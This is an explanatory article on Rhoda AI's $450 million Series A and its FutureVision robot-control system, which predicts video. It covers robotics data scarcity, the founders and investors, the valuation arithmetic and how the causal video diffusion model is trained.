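# Rhoda AI's $450 million launch and its FutureVision system for controlling robots by predicting video

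## What Rhoda AI announced, and why robot training data is scarce

On 10 March 2026 Rhoda AI, a robotics company in Palo Alto, California, ended 18 months of secrecy and announced that it had raised $450 million in a Series A, usually a start-up's first large round of venture capital. The round valued the company at $1.7 billion, according to Sriram's Reuters report of the same day, *Rhoda AI raises $450 million at $1.7 billion valuation*. Rhoda also unveiled FutureVision, which generates a short video of what should happen next in front of a robot and converts that video into movement. In its press release, the company presented FutureVision as a system for factories and warehouses where layouts change, unfamiliar objects appear and work does not follow a predictable order. It said many robots that run on existing AI models still struggle in such places.

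### From fixed paths to learned policies

Most robot arms in factories today do not learn. An engineer records a series of positions, called waypoints, and the arm repeatedly moves through them in order. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, a 2026 paper on combining such scripts with learned control, describes the typical industrial robot as largely replaying recorded motions with little feedback from sensors. That is enough for welding car bodies, because they arrive in the same place every time.

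Opening a cardboard box is harder to script. (Two robot arms do it in the photograph that accompanies The Robot Report's *Rhoda AI exits stealth with $450M to train robots from video* (2026).) A script might lower a blade to a set point, draw it forty centimetres along the tape, then grip a flap and lift. This works thousands of times if every box arrives square to the arm. If a box is turned by twenty degrees, the blade follows the same path and cuts into the cardboard, because the script doesn't account for where the tape is. If a flap is torn, the gripper closes on air and the arm moves on to the next waypoint anyway. An engineer can add a camera that locates the box, or a routine for torn flaps, but someone has to foresee each case and pay for the programming. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey of the research literature, reports that classical automation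 is commonly criticised as brittle under even minor changes.

The alternative is to make the robot's movements depend on what its cameras show. Roboticists call the rule or model that decides what a robot does next, given what it observes, a policy. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write a learned policy as

$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t)$$

where $o_t$ is the observation at time $t$ and $A_t$ is a short run of future actions. For the box, $o_t$ would hold the current camera images, the instruction "open the box" and the present position of the arms, and $A_t$ would hold the next stretch of motor commands. Since the images enter the calculation, a rotated box can produce a rotated cut. Whether it does so in practice depends on the examples that went into training.

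Those examples usually come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through the task remotely. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, compares the work to puppeteering. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), he describes human trainers choosing every motion of the robot, over and over, while a computer records video from several cameras and the position of every motor over time. These recordings are valuable because they capture both the sight of a flap lifting and the motor positions that lifted it. But they are slow to make, and a policy trained on them can fail just outside the range of the examples. Jagdeep Singh, Rhoda's chief executive, gave Bloomberg the example of a robot handling a phone. If the model was trained by teleoperation, he said, a change in the phone's orientation "might be enough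 to cause the model to fail" (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Rhoda AI raises $450M to build foundational robotics models*, 2026).

Developers train in two stages so that they need fewer recordings. Pretraining uses very large, general datasets. Post-training uses a smaller set chosen for the intended robot and task, such as recordings of these particular arms opening these particular boxes. The best-known robot policies built this way are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Developers take a model already trained on images and text from the web and train it further to output robot actions. RT-2, the 2023 system that introduced the term, represented its actions as if they were words of text. Web training gives a VLA a good deal of knowledge about what tape and flaps are, and it can match "open the small one first" to the right object. But it has to learn how a flap bends and springs back under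 a gripper mostly from recordings of movement.

In open-loop control, a robot would photograph the box once, plan the whole cut and carry it out without looking again. In closed-loop control, the robot looks again after acting and revises its next action, so the cut can follow the box if it slides when the blade bites. Rhoda's press release says its loop repeats "every few hundred milliseconds", while Sriram reports for Reuters that the cycle repeats dozens of times per second, which is roughly ten times as fast. Rhoda's system has a slower stage that predicts video and a faster one that controls the arm, so the Reuters figure may refer to the second, though Sriram does not say so. VLAs also take in new images and compute new actions several times a second, so closed-loop control alone does not set Rhoda apart from them.

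### The argument from scarce data

Andrew Wooten, a co-founder of Rhoda, explained the company's reasoning in an interview with the writer John Koetsier (transcript in Koetsier, *Rhoda AI*). He said OpenAI built ChatGPT by pretraining a model on practically all the text on the internet, which taught it grammar and reasoning, and then fine-tuning it on about 10,000 examples of questions and answers, which taught it to be a helpful assistant. Video models were trained in a similar way, but Wooten says robotics models can't be because "there is no internet-scale robot data".

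On Wooten's account, VLAs are a flawed workaround. They are first trained on language and images, so they learn to recognise and describe objects but not how objects move. Such a model "might be able to realize, 'This is a bottle,'" he says, but it is unreliable at picking the bottle up because it learns that skill only from the robot recordings added afterwards. Laboratories responded by gathering more recordings, and Wooten mentions totals of 70,000, 100,000 and even 700,000 hours. He thinks this is "never going to scale". Web video already exists in vast quantity and shows hands gripping, lids opening and objects falling. A model that learns to continue such videos should learn how objects behave physically, and would then need robot recordings only to learn how to control its particular body.

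The claim that robot data is scarce has wide support. In August 2025, Goldberg estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model, while the largest teleoperated dataset reported at the time amounted to about one year. Kadam and Parsa give similar figures for robot data, with about 10,000 hours (about fourteen months of continuous recording) for π0, a prominent VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, and about 20,000 hours (a little over two years) for LingBot-VLA, a January 2026 model. *What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning* (2026) likewise puts the gap between web data and robot action data at several orders of magnitude, and treats it as a basic limit on the field.

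Robot data is short on variety as well as hours. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), another survey, says that robot recordings usually cover a limited set of environments, objects and tasks. Lin, Arora and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute say that their own kind of policy has limited ability to generalise, even after training on extensive data from many tasks, because the data's coverage is insufficient. A robot trained on a thousand recordings of one sturdy box on one table would learn little about handling a crushed box on a conveyor belt. People post text and video on the web for their own reasons, but someone has to set up and run a robot to make a robot recording, and the motor positions in it are specific to that robot's joints.

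Wooten's diagnosis of VLAs is more open to dispute, though some good evidence supports it. When Physical Intelligence removed different kinds of training data from π0.5, a later model, it found that data from other robots and environments mattered a great deal for performance in homes the robot had never seen. Web data helped mainly with unfamiliar objects, and its effect on overall task success was not statistically significant. This is roughly what one would expect if pictures and text teach a robot to recognise things but not to handle them. Kadam and Parsa also describe LIBERO-PRO, a test that makes small changes to a standard set of simulated tasks. OpenVLA and π0 both succeeded more than 90% of the time on the original tasks but fell to 0% when the testers moved the objects slightly, while π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks. The result shows brittleness more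 clearly than its cause, since a policy of any design might memorise positions if its training examples barely varied.

However, Wooten's description of VLAs fits the early ones better than later ones. π0.5 carried out long cleaning jobs in unfamiliar homes, and π*0.6 learned to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes partly from its own attempts. Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, also a VLA, was pretrained on data that included 20,000 hours of first-person human video, so it did not learn about movement from robot recordings alone. Some recent VLAs also predict future images, and Kadam and Parsa describe the boundary between VLAs and video-prediction models as blurring.

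No one has shown that collecting robot data cannot scale. LingBot-VLA's developers reported steady gains as they enlarged its training set from 3,000 hours to 20,000. Goldberg agrees with Wooten about the shortage, but he proposes putting robots to work on narrow jobs with the help of conventional engineering and saving the data they record. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, gathered 22 years of robot data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. That is about twenty times the size of the teleoperated dataset he cites, although it comes from a far narrower range of work than a general-purpose robot would need. Goldberg and Wooten each have a commercial interest in the approach they favor.

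Rhoda has staked the company on turning abundant video into competent robot movement. Goldberg estimates that YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of video. Rhoda uses a small part of the available video. It says in its press release that it uses hundreds of millions of videos, and RoboPapers, a podcast that interviewed its researchers, gives the total as "hundreds of years". That is still on the order of a hundred times as long as LingBot-VLA's recordings.

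But a web video of someone opening a box contains no motor commands, so Goldberg doubts that video can fill the gap. He writes that recovering precise finger and object motions from a flat image is a grand challenge that researchers do not expect to solve in the foreseeable future, and that an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. His objection applies most directly to methods that try to turn web videos into ready-made robot recordings. Rhoda instead trains a model to predict how a scene will look next and uses a smaller set of robot data to link the pictures to motor commands, so it does not need to measure the hands in its web videos. Precision still matters, because the robot will follow the predicted video, and a flap that bends plausibly on screen may not bend that way in the gripper. Wooten says the physics in the video has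 to be accurate enough to control a robot, and gives this as one reason Rhoda spent its first year and a half on the video model.

Other researchers have taken the same approach. *mimic-video* (2025), published three months before Rhoda's launch, describes a policy that leaves a pretrained video model unchanged and trains only a separate part that works out the motor commands, to avoid training the video model on scarce robot data. According to the Kempner Institute's *A New Kind of AI Model Gives Robots a Visual Imagination*, Yilun Du and his collaborators at Harvard built a system in which a robot uses video to envision its actions before carrying them out. However, a model trained on video is weaker at following and reasoning about language. Wooten expects to add a separate language model to converse with human operators and break their requests down into short instructions for the video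 model.

### The product and the architecture

Rhoda's answer to the data shortage is the Direct Video-Action model, or DVA, an architecture in which a video model predicts the near future and a second model turns that prediction into robot actions. In the box example, the video model would generate the next moment of the flap rising, and the second model would work out how the arms must move to raise it. FutureVision is the product built on this architecture. Rhoda runs it on its own systems and expects to eventually license it to other companies for their robots.

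Rhoda does not apply this distinction strictly. Its press release first calls FutureVision "a new approach to robotic intelligence" and later describes it as a foundation model based on the DVA. The distinction matters when evaluating Rhoda's results because its researchers discuss their work under the architecture's name, while a customer would be buying the product. A manufacturer that licensed FutureVision for its own robot arms would still need data recorded for those arms, because post-training is when the model learns how a particular robot moves.

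## The founders, the stealth period and the $450 million round

Rhoda's plan to teach robots from ordinary video grew out of earlier work teaching computers about solid objects from ordinary photographs. Eric Ryan Chan, the company's chief science officer, worked on both. Stock Analysis' *Rhoda AI Stock* page lists him as one of five people who founded Rhoda in 2024, along with Jagdeep Singh, Gordon Wetzstein, Andrew Wooten and Changan Chen.

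Singh, the chief executive, had long experience starting and financing technology companies. Wetzstein is a professor at Stanford University and heads its Computational Imaging Lab, which combines cameras and optics with software that reconstructs scenes. Chan was also a researcher at Stanford, and before Rhoda he was a generative model architect at World Labs, a start-up that builds models of three-dimensional worlds. Wooten has explained the company's method and choice of market in interviews. Rhoda AI names neither Wooten nor Chen in its launch press release, and Stock Analysis gives Chen no title, so Chen's contribution to the company is unclear.

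Chan and Wetzstein had worked mainly on images rather than robots, which probably helps explain why Rhoda treats robot control as a video problem.

### From photographs to video

Chan wrote his doctorate on modelling 3D spaces, and Wooten told Koetsier how that work led to Rhoda. Chan trained his 3D scene generator on ordinary images, because their supply is practically unlimited. He thought the two obvious alternatives, building scenes in a simulator and scanning real places with a special camera, would not give enough scale or variety.

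It isn't obvious that this should work, since a photograph has no depth. In one common technique, the model generates a 3D scene, places an imaginary camera in it and computes the flat picture the camera would take. A second network learns to tell these pictures from real photographs. Training then adjusts the first model until the second can no longer tell them apart.

Suppose the model generates a chair that is as flat as a cardboard cut-out. From the front it looks fine. From the side the imaginary camera records a thin strip, and no photograph of a chair looks like that. To pass from every angle, the model has to give the chair a real seat and a real back, even though nobody ever showed it a 3D chair. In symbols, the picture is

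$$I = R(S, c)$$

where $S$ is the scene, $c$ is the position of the camera and $R$ is the calculation that turns a scene into a flat image. The training data contains only examples of $I$, and the model has to find an $S$ that would produce them.

Chan saw the same situation in robotics, according to Wooten. Robot researchers also had simulators, and they had teleoperation, which is slow and narrow, much like 3D scanning. Internet video could serve the purpose that photographs had served. Wooten cites Sora, OpenAI's video generator, as a sign that video models learn some physics. It could produce a realistic horse walking up a hill, with physics that was plausible but "not perfect".

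The parallel is incomplete, though. $R$ is mostly geometry that a programmer can write down in advance, so an error in the flat picture can be traced back to an error in the scene, and photographs alone are enough. Nobody has a comparable formula for predicting video of a particular robot from its motor commands, because the relationship depends on the robot's joints, its grippers and whatever it is touching. Chan's earlier success is therefore a reason to think that a model can learn about movement from video, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can then move an arm.

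### Eighteen months in stealth

Rhoda worked in stealth, meaning without publicity, for 18 months starting in about September 2024. According to Wooten, it spent most of that time on the video model.

Wooten says that before the launch Rhoda talked to dozens of potential customers, assessed hundreds of possible uses and surveyed more than 120 hardware options. By the time of the launch, it had also run tests with an automotive company, according to SiliconANGLE. Rhoda published almost nothing about this work at the time. A profile still on the funding site Founder Lodge in March 2026 said the company was "working with select partners as we prepare for public launch", and described its field only as embodied intelligence, meaning AI that acts through a physical body.

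Forbes wrote about Rhoda on 15 October 2025, five months before the launch, in an article headlined "These Well-Funded AI Startups Are Building Humanoid Robots In Stealth". In the article's summary, which the jobs site Simplify reproduces, Forbes describes Rhoda and another start-up, Genesis AI, as "flush with hundreds of millions of dollars in new funding". Forbes wrote that both companies hoped their humanoids could compete with those of Figure AI and Tesla.

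Forbes presented Rhoda as a maker of humanoids, while Rhoda led its own announcement in March with FutureVision, the software. The two descriptions are compatible, since Singh said at the launch that Rhoda planned to build humanoid-style robots, and Wooten says the founders started with the model because they thought it was what held robots back. But anyone who had read only the Forbes headline would have expected Rhoda to show a robot of its own in March, whereas it mostly showed its model running on industrial arms it had bought.

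Genesis AI (2025) had announced $105 million in July 2025. If the phrase "hundreds of millions" means at least $200 million between the two companies, and Genesis had raised nothing more since July, Rhoda already had roughly $100 million by October 2025. This is a loose estimate from one sentence, but it suggests that Rhoda had raised a large sum well before it announced its $450 million, which complicates the arithmetic of the round.

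### Singh and QuantumScape

Rhoda is Singh's seventh company, as his investor Navin Chaddha noted in an interview that the venture firm Mayfield published for the launch. Singh's earlier companies include Lightera Networks, which the telecoms supplier Ciena bought in 1999, and Infinera, a maker of optical networking equipment that went public in 2007. QuantumScape, a battery company in San Jose, California, is the best known and most disputed of them.

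QuantumScape set out to make a battery with an electrode of pure lithium metal, a problem researchers had worked on for five decades. An ordinary lithium-ion cell holds its lithium in graphite when charged. Using lithium metal instead would raise the battery's energy density by about 50%, but the metal tends to grow spikes, called dendrites, as the cell charges. A spike that reaches the opposite electrode short-circuits the cell and can start a fire.

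In September 2020, after a decade of secrecy, QuantumScape announced that it had invented a ceramic material that sealed off the lithium and kept dendrites from growing. The company claimed its battery would charge in 15 minutes, last for 150,000 miles and let the price of an electric car fall to $30,000. It acknowledged that it had made only single-layer cells so far and still had to scale them up. Two months later QuantumScape went public through a reverse merger, in which a private company combines with one already listed on the stock market. It had no revenue, but investors soon valued it at $59 billion, more than General Motors.

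QuantumScape's market value had fallen 88%, to about $7.2 billion, by early 2022, when Steve LeVine examined the company for The Information. LeVine attributes the fall to investors leaving young electric-vehicle and battery companies in general. He was more interested in the company's habit of making "bold and showy claims". In a webinar on 27 January 2022, QuantumScape said that its cells could charge in 15 minutes, 400 times in a row, without internal damage. Rival battery makers and independent researchers asked in response whether the company was cutting corners, since it had run the tests on small one-layer cells. A car battery needs cells with many layers, and good results from one layer may not carry over to them.

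Richard Wang, the chief executive of a competitor, Cuberg, led the criticism. He suggested to LeVine that the tests were stunts to distract investors and researchers from how hard it would be to reach commercial scale. Wang had an obvious interest in saying so. Singh had been accusing other lithium-metal companies of wasting their time on the wrong approach.

QuantumScape moved beyond single-layer cells and shipped 24-layer prototypes to carmakers in December 2022. In January 2024 PowerCo, Volkswagen's battery company, reported that one of these prototypes had kept about 95% of its capacity after more than 1,000 charging cycles. Volkswagen had invested in QuantumScape, so PowerCo had a stake in the result, but it was also a prospective customer and ran the test in its own laboratory. Singh handed the chief executive role to Siva Sivaram in February 2024 and stayed on as chairman. QuantumScape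 had aimed to sell batteries by the middle of the decade, but in 2025 it was still supplying samples to carmakers.

Singh's critics were right that a single-layer result was a long way from a product, but the technology could be scaled further, as he had said. None of this is evidence about Rhoda's robots, which depend on a different technology and scientific team.

### Who invested, and who led

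Rhoda lists nine investment firms in its press release. Temasek belongs to the government of Singapore. Premji Invest manages money for the Indian technology billionaire Azim Premji and his foundation. Leitmotif's managing partner, Jens Wiese, is a former Volkswagen executive. The other six are Mayfield, Khosla Ventures, Xora, Prelude Ventures, Matter Venture Partners and Capricorn Investment Group. Rhoda also names one individual, the venture capitalist John Doerr, though its wording does not rule out others. Chaddha of Mayfield sits on Rhoda's board, and Singh thanked him for helping to build and finance the company.

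A venture round normally has a lead investor, which negotiates the price and terms and often puts in the most money. Rhoda didn't name one, and other sources disagree:

- SiliconANGLE reports that Premji Invest led the round, and so does Simplify in its summary of Bloomberg's article of 10 March.
- TBPN Digest's *Rhoda AI emerges from stealth with $450M Series A* (2026), a written summary of an interview that Singh gave on launch day, has Khosla Ventures as the lead.
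- WSGR, the law firm that advised Rhoda on the deal, describes all nine firms and Doerr as having led it.

The law firm would know who led the round, but its sentence probably isn't meant to identify the lead investor. It lists the investors in the same order as Rhoda's press release and adds "among others", so it looks like a copied list with "led by" in front. Ten leaders would also be very unusual. The TBPN summary is weak evidence because it doesn't quote Singh on this point. He may have mentioned Khosla as an important backer, which the summary then misreported as leading the round.

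Premji Invest most likely led the round. Bloomberg, which named Premji as the lead, interviewed Singh for its article, and Rhoda quoted the firm's managing partner, Sandesh Patnam, at length in its press release, as companies often do with a lead investor. SiliconANGLE also named Premji, but it drew on Bloomberg's article, so the two reports may be only one independent source. Premji and Khosla could also have led the round together, or each could have led a different part of it, though nobody has reported either.

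The investors who have given their reasons make a similar case. Patnam said that the first company to deploy capable robots at scale would "kick start a powerful data flywheel". Robots at work record situations that researchers would not think to stage, and these recordings improve the model, which allows the robots to do more work. If that's right, being early matters a great deal, and it could make sense to raise hundreds of millions of dollars before there is much revenue. The same argument would apply to any of Rhoda's competitors that deployed capable robots at scale first.

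Mayfield's *Why We Backed Rhoda AI* (2026) estimates that the world spends roughly $30 trillion a year on manual labour and expects Rhoda to earn about $100 million a year from every 1,000 robots. In his interview with Chaddha, Singh gave a much lower estimate of the market, at $4 trillion to $5 trillion for the United States and more than $10 trillion worldwide. The threefold difference hardly affects the investment case, because either worldwide figure is thousands of times the value of the company. The revenue estimate is more informative. Investors valued Rhoda at $1.7 billion, which is 17 times what it would earn in a year from 1,000 robots, and it had not yet deployed that many.

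### What the $1.7 billion includes

A start-up's valuation can mean two things. The pre-money valuation is what investors agree the company is worth before their cash arrives, and the post-money valuation adds the cash:

$$V_{\text{post}} = V_{\text{pre}} + I$$

where $I$ is the new investment. The new investors' share of the company is $I / V_{\text{post}}$. If $1.7 billion is the post-money figure, Rhoda was worth $1.25 billion before the round and sold

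$$\frac{450}{1700} \approx 26\%$$

of itself. If $1.7 billion is the pre-money figure, the company was worth $2.15 billion afterwards and sold $450/2150$, or about 21%. For a founder who owned 20% beforehand, the difference is between ending up with 14.7% and with 15.8%.

Rhoda gave no valuation in its press release, and Singh disclosed none in the interview that TBPN Digest summarises. Sriram reports the $1.7 billion for Reuters without saying whether it is pre-money or post-money. Simplify, summarising the Bloomberg article, calls it "post-money". This reading is more believable because Bloomberg has also described other robotics valuations as including the money raised. That makes 26% the better estimate of the share of the company sold in the round, provided that all $450 million was new money.

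Public information doesn't settle whether the $450 million includes money raised in 2025. Simplify lists Rhoda's total funding as $680 million over three rounds, without explaining where the figure comes from. Stock Analysis gives a total of $450 million, the same as the Series A alone. There are at least two possible explanations for the $230 million difference. Rhoda may have raised $230 million in earlier rounds and then $450 million more, or the $450 million may already include money from 2025, in which case Simplify has counted some of it twice. The Forbes summary of October 2025 suggests that substantial money came in early, which fits both explanations.

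The Series A investors would own more of Rhoda if some of the $450 million had arrived earlier, at a lower valuation. Suppose, as an illustration, that $230 million arrived in 2025 at a post-money valuation of $1 billion, and the other $220 million arrived in March 2026 at $1.7 billion. The March investors would have bought 220/1700, or about 13%, and diluted the 2025 investors' stake from 23% to about 20%. Together they would own 33% of Rhoda, instead of the 26% that $450 million would buy at $1.7 billion. The new cash in March would also be less than half of the headline figure.

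Even a firm post-money valuation is only a rough measure of what a company is worth. Analysts calculate this valuation by multiplying the price of the newest shares by the total number of shares. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before founders and employees receive anything if the company is sold for a low price. Ordinary shares lack that protection and are worth less, so the calculation tends to overstate the company's value. Rhoda hasn't published the terms of its shares.

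### How the price compares

Simplify puts a typical Series A at about $15 million, so Rhoda's was about thirty times as large. Other robotics companies are a fairer comparison, because they were also raising unusually large amounts in this period. Bloomberg reported on the financing of two other developers of general-purpose robot models in *Nvidia-Backed Robotics Firm Generalist AI Valued at $2 Billion* (2026) and *Robotics Startup Physical Intelligence Valued at $5.6 Billion* (2025). Humanoid, a London company that builds wheeled robots, raised money four months after Rhoda, according to SiliconANGLE's *Humanoid raises $152M at $1.35B valuation to bring human-like robots into factories* (2026). Figure (2025), the humanoid maker that Forbes named as a competitor, also announced a round.

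| Company | Date | Amount raised | Valuation | Share sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhoda AI | March 2026 | $450 million | $1.7 billion, probably post-money | about 26%, if all the money was new |
| Generalist AI | June 2026 | $400 million | $2 billion post-money | 20% |
| Humanoid | July 2026 | $152 million | $1.35 billion, pre- or post-money unclear | about 10–11% |
| Physical Intelligence | November 2025 | $600 million | $5.6 billion post-money | about 11% |
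| Figure | September 2025 | over $1 billion | $39 billion post-money | about 3% |

Generalist is the closest match to Rhoda. It also started in 2024, raised a similar amount, and had a slightly higher valuation. Its investors included Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who co-founded World Labs, where Chan used to work. Physical Intelligence was worth more than three times as much as Rhoda, but it had already published several of the vision-language-action models that Rhoda's founders criticise.

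Humanoid also raised a Series A, according to *London robotics startup Humanoid raises $152M Series A* (Stanciuc, 2026). It claimed 34,000 pre-orders and had Bosch lined up as its manufacturer, yet investors valued it below Rhoda. This suggests that investors were paying for Rhoda's model and team more than for proven demand. It doesn't show that Rhoda was overpriced, because a pre-order may commit a customer to very little.

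Investors had also put $150 million into The Bot Company, a home-robot start-up, at a $2 billion valuation before it had released any product (Hu, Tong and Cai, 2025, *Former Cruise CEO Vogt's robotics startup valued at $2 billion*). The article cites an estimate from the data firm PitchBook that venture investors put $6.1 billion into robotics in all of 2024. Rhoda's round equals about 7% of that.

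Rhoda stands out more for the share of the company it sold than for its valuation. A quarter is a lot for a start-up valued in the billions to sell in one round, although a company building both a large video model and its own robots has more to pay for than one that only writes software. The percentage may also be misleading if the $450 million combines several payments. FieldAI (2025), which makes control software for robots on construction sites and in mines, announced $405 million in August 2025 and said the sum covered two consecutive rounds. Contrary Research puts its valuation that month at $2 billion. Dividing the $405 million by that valuation would give a stake of about 20%, but that would be wrong if the two rounds had different prices.

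Khosla Ventures and Temasek backed both Rhoda and FieldAI, and Khosla also co-led Genesis AI's $105 million round. Venture firms expect most of their investments to fail and a few to cover the losses, so they may back competing approaches. An investment in Rhoda therefore doesn't mean a firm has concluded that video prediction will beat the alternatives.

Rhoda doesn't appear to have raised more money since the launch. Simplify's profile, which mentions hiring in November 2026, still lists the Series A as the company's latest stage, and Stock Analysis shows no later round.

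## How the video model is trained to predict what happens next

Rhoda trains its video model to generate the next frames of a video from the frames so far. The later frames of each clip are the correct answer, so nobody has to label the clip or attach motor commands to it. In *Causal Video Models Are Data-Efficient Robot Policy Learners* (2026), a technical post from the month of the launch, Rhoda AI argues that no other training task teaches a model as much of the physics that robots need.

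### Building a frame out of noise

Suppose a clip shows a gripper lifting the flap of a cardboard box, and the model has to produce the next frame. The flap might bend or it might tear. If the model is trained to output a picture directly, with a penalty for every pixel that differs from the real frame, the output with the lowest average error is a blurry blend of both outcomes that matches neither. Diffusion models avoid this by building the picture in many small steps.

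During training, the computer takes the real next frame and mixes it with random static. Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Causality in Video Diffusers is Separable from Denoising*, write the mixture as

$$x_i^t = (1-t)\,x_i + t\,\epsilon_i$$

where $x_i$ is the real frame at position $i$, $\epsilon_i$ is the noise, and $t$ runs from 0 (a clean frame) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives the mixture, the noise level and the earlier frames. Its job is to output $\epsilon_i - x_i$, the direction that leads from the picture to the noise, and training reduces the squared error of that output.

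For example, if a pixel has a brightness of 0.8, the noise is −0.5 and $t$ is 0.5, the mixture is 0.15 and the correct output is −1.3. Subtracting half of −1.3 from 0.15 goes back from $t = 0.5$ to $t = 0$ and recovers the original 0.8. The network is given the 0.15 but not the original brightness or the noise, so it has to estimate the −1.3 using the surrounding pixels and the earlier frames.

To generate a new frame, the computer starts with pure noise, uses the network to calculate a direction, changes the frame slightly in that direction and repeats. Bai and colleagues used 50 steps per frame in one test. The first estimates are blurry because the flap could still bend or tear. Once the frame is slightly closer to one outcome, later estimates sharpen that outcome. The earlier frames of the video matter most at the start, when the noisy frame holds no information about where the flap is.

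### Why the model uses only the past

Many leading video generators are bidirectional, meaning they denoise all the frames of a clip together and let information flow both ways in time. If frame 40 shows a box with its flap open, the generator can use that to work out frame 20. This produces very good pictures, but Bai and colleagues point out that no frame is ready until they all are, which rules out real-time use. A robot in the middle of opening a box also can't draw on later frames, because they haven't been recorded yet.

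A causal video model predicts each frame from past frames only. It breaks the probability of a whole video into a chain of predictions:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_N) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for all the frames before frame $i$. *Long-Context State-Space Video World Models*, a 2025 paper on video models with long memories, describes the usual way to enforce this. *Long-Context State-Space Video World Models* (2025) explains that developers put a mask on the network's attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the video, so that each part can draw only on its own frame and earlier ones. Later frames then can't change what the network has already computed about earlier ones. It can store those results and add each new camera image without reprocessing the whole history, which saves a lot of work when the history is hundreds of frames long.

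A developer can get a causal model by training one from scratch or by converting an existing bidirectional generator. Rhoda AI trained its own, and in its press release it calls the pretraining "natively autoregressive," meaning that the model generated video in sequence from the start. Conversion would have been cheaper. Bai and colleagues got a working causal model by converting Wan 2.1, an open-source text-to-video generator.

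The argument for starting from scratch is that the two jobs differ. Developers build generators like Wan to make attractive clips from a written prompt, whereas a robot needs a model that follows a long history closely and gets the physics right. Lu, Shi and colleagues (2026) reached the same view as Rhoda four months after its launch. They call generators made for content creation "inherently inadequate for physical environments", and they built LingBot-VA 2.0, a causal video-action model, from the ground up for robots. (Despite its name, it has a different design from LingBot-VLA.)

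Other results suggest that a converted model can perform almost as well as one trained from scratch. Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *History-Guided Video Diffusion*, used the same method to train one model from scratch and fine-tune a conventional generator. The model trained from scratch had a Fréchet video distance of 4.3 and the fine-tuned one 4.7, where a lower score means the generated videos are statistically closer to real ones. However, both models were bidirectional and the clips were only 16 frames long, so the gap could be wider with hundreds of frames. The mimic-video policy also runs on an existing video model. Rhoda's choice to train from scratch is reasonable for a company that can afford it, but there is little evidence that it was necessary.

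### Context Amortization

Training with a long history takes a lot of computation. Suppose the model should use 200 past frames as context. The straightforward method is to run 200 clean frames through the network, add noise to frame 201 and train the network to restore it. The network then has to process 200 frames of history for each prediction it learns from.

Rhoda's solution is called Context Amortization, after the accounting term for spreading a cost over many uses. The network encodes the clean frames once and uses that encoding to make a prediction at every position in the clip. In the notation above, the training objective is

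$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i=2}^{201} \mathbb{E}_{t_i,\,\epsilon_i}\left[\left\| (\epsilon_i - x_i) - v_\theta\!\left(x_i^{t_i},\, t_i,\, x_{<i}\right)\right\|^2\right]$$

where $v_\theta$ is the network's output. Each term is a denoising task like the one for the flap. The first restores frame 2 given frame 1, the next restores frame 3 given frames 1 and 2, and the last restores frame 201 given all 200 frames before it. The history $x_{<i}$ carries no noise. One encoding of the context now supports 200 predictions instead of one.

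This only works in a causal model. In a bidirectional one, the encoding of frame 50 would already contain information from frame 51, so the network could read off the answer instead of predicting it. *Generative Pre-trained Autoregressive Diffusion Transformer* (2025) describes an arrangement that prevents such leaks and closely resembles Rhoda's. It uses both clean and noisy frames, and each noisy frame can draw only on itself and earlier clean frames.

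Context Amortization makes training much more efficient, but it cuts computation by less than 200-fold because the network still has to process every noisy frame. The straightforward method processes 201 frames per prediction, while Context Amortization processes 400 frames for 200 predictions, or two per prediction. That is about a hundredth of the computation, assuming that noisy and clean frames take equal computation and leaving out the extra computation for attention over long histories. The predictions are also not all equally useful, since only the last has the full 200 frames of context and the average is about 100. Successive frames of a clip look alike, so the model learns less from 200 predictions on one clip than from 200 on different clips.

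Bai and colleagues found a related kind of waste. In their converted model, the features in the middle layers barely changed while the network denoised a frame, with a similarity above 0.95 across all 50 steps, so the network was recomputing nearly the same information about the scene at each step. They then built a model that processes the history once per frame and reuses the result at every step. Its videos were as good as those of comparable causal models or better. Rhoda reuses the encoding across predictions rather than across denoising steps, but the result supports the idea that one pass over clean history captures most of what the model needs.

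### The alternative: noise on every frame

In teacher forcing, a model is trained to continue from the correct earlier frames. When it generates a long video, however, it has to continue from its own frames, which contain small mistakes that were not in the training examples. These mistakes build on one another until the video is no longer coherent.

*Diffusion Forcing* (Chen, Marti Monso et al., 2024) proposed training on imperfect history instead, by giving every frame its own random noise level, including the frames that serve as context. The objective is the one above with a noisy history, so $x_{<i}$ becomes $x_{<i}^{t_{<i}}$. (Chen and colleagues have the network predict the noise itself, which is mathematically interchangeable.) They treat noise as a partial mask. A frame of pure noise is completely hidden and a lightly noised one is mostly visible, so the model learns to fill in any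 mixture of the two. The method is widely used, and *Compression Forcing* (November 2026) calls it a prevailing paradigm.

The drawback for a robot is that this training almost never includes a long, clean history. Say that each frame has a 10% chance of being nearly clean. The chance that 200 frames in a row are all nearly clean is

$$0.1^{200} = 10^{-200}$$

so it will not happen in any training run. A typical clip would have about 20 nearly clean frames scattered among 180 noisier ones. For even half of the clips to have a clean history, each frame would need a chance of more than 99.6%, and by then the method would hardly be adding noise at all. Yet a working robot supplies the model with clean camera frames all the time. Bai and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between training and use, though they say teacher forcing has a mismatch of its own.

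A network can handle combinations of noise levels it never saw in training, so the problem is less severe than the number $10^{-200}$ makes it look. Chen and colleagues prove that their objective is a valid substitute for maximising the likelihood of every possible sequence of noise levels at once, including the one with no noise. Their proof assumes unlimited capacity, but a real network has to use some of its capacity on noisy histories, which a robot with a working camera rarely produces.

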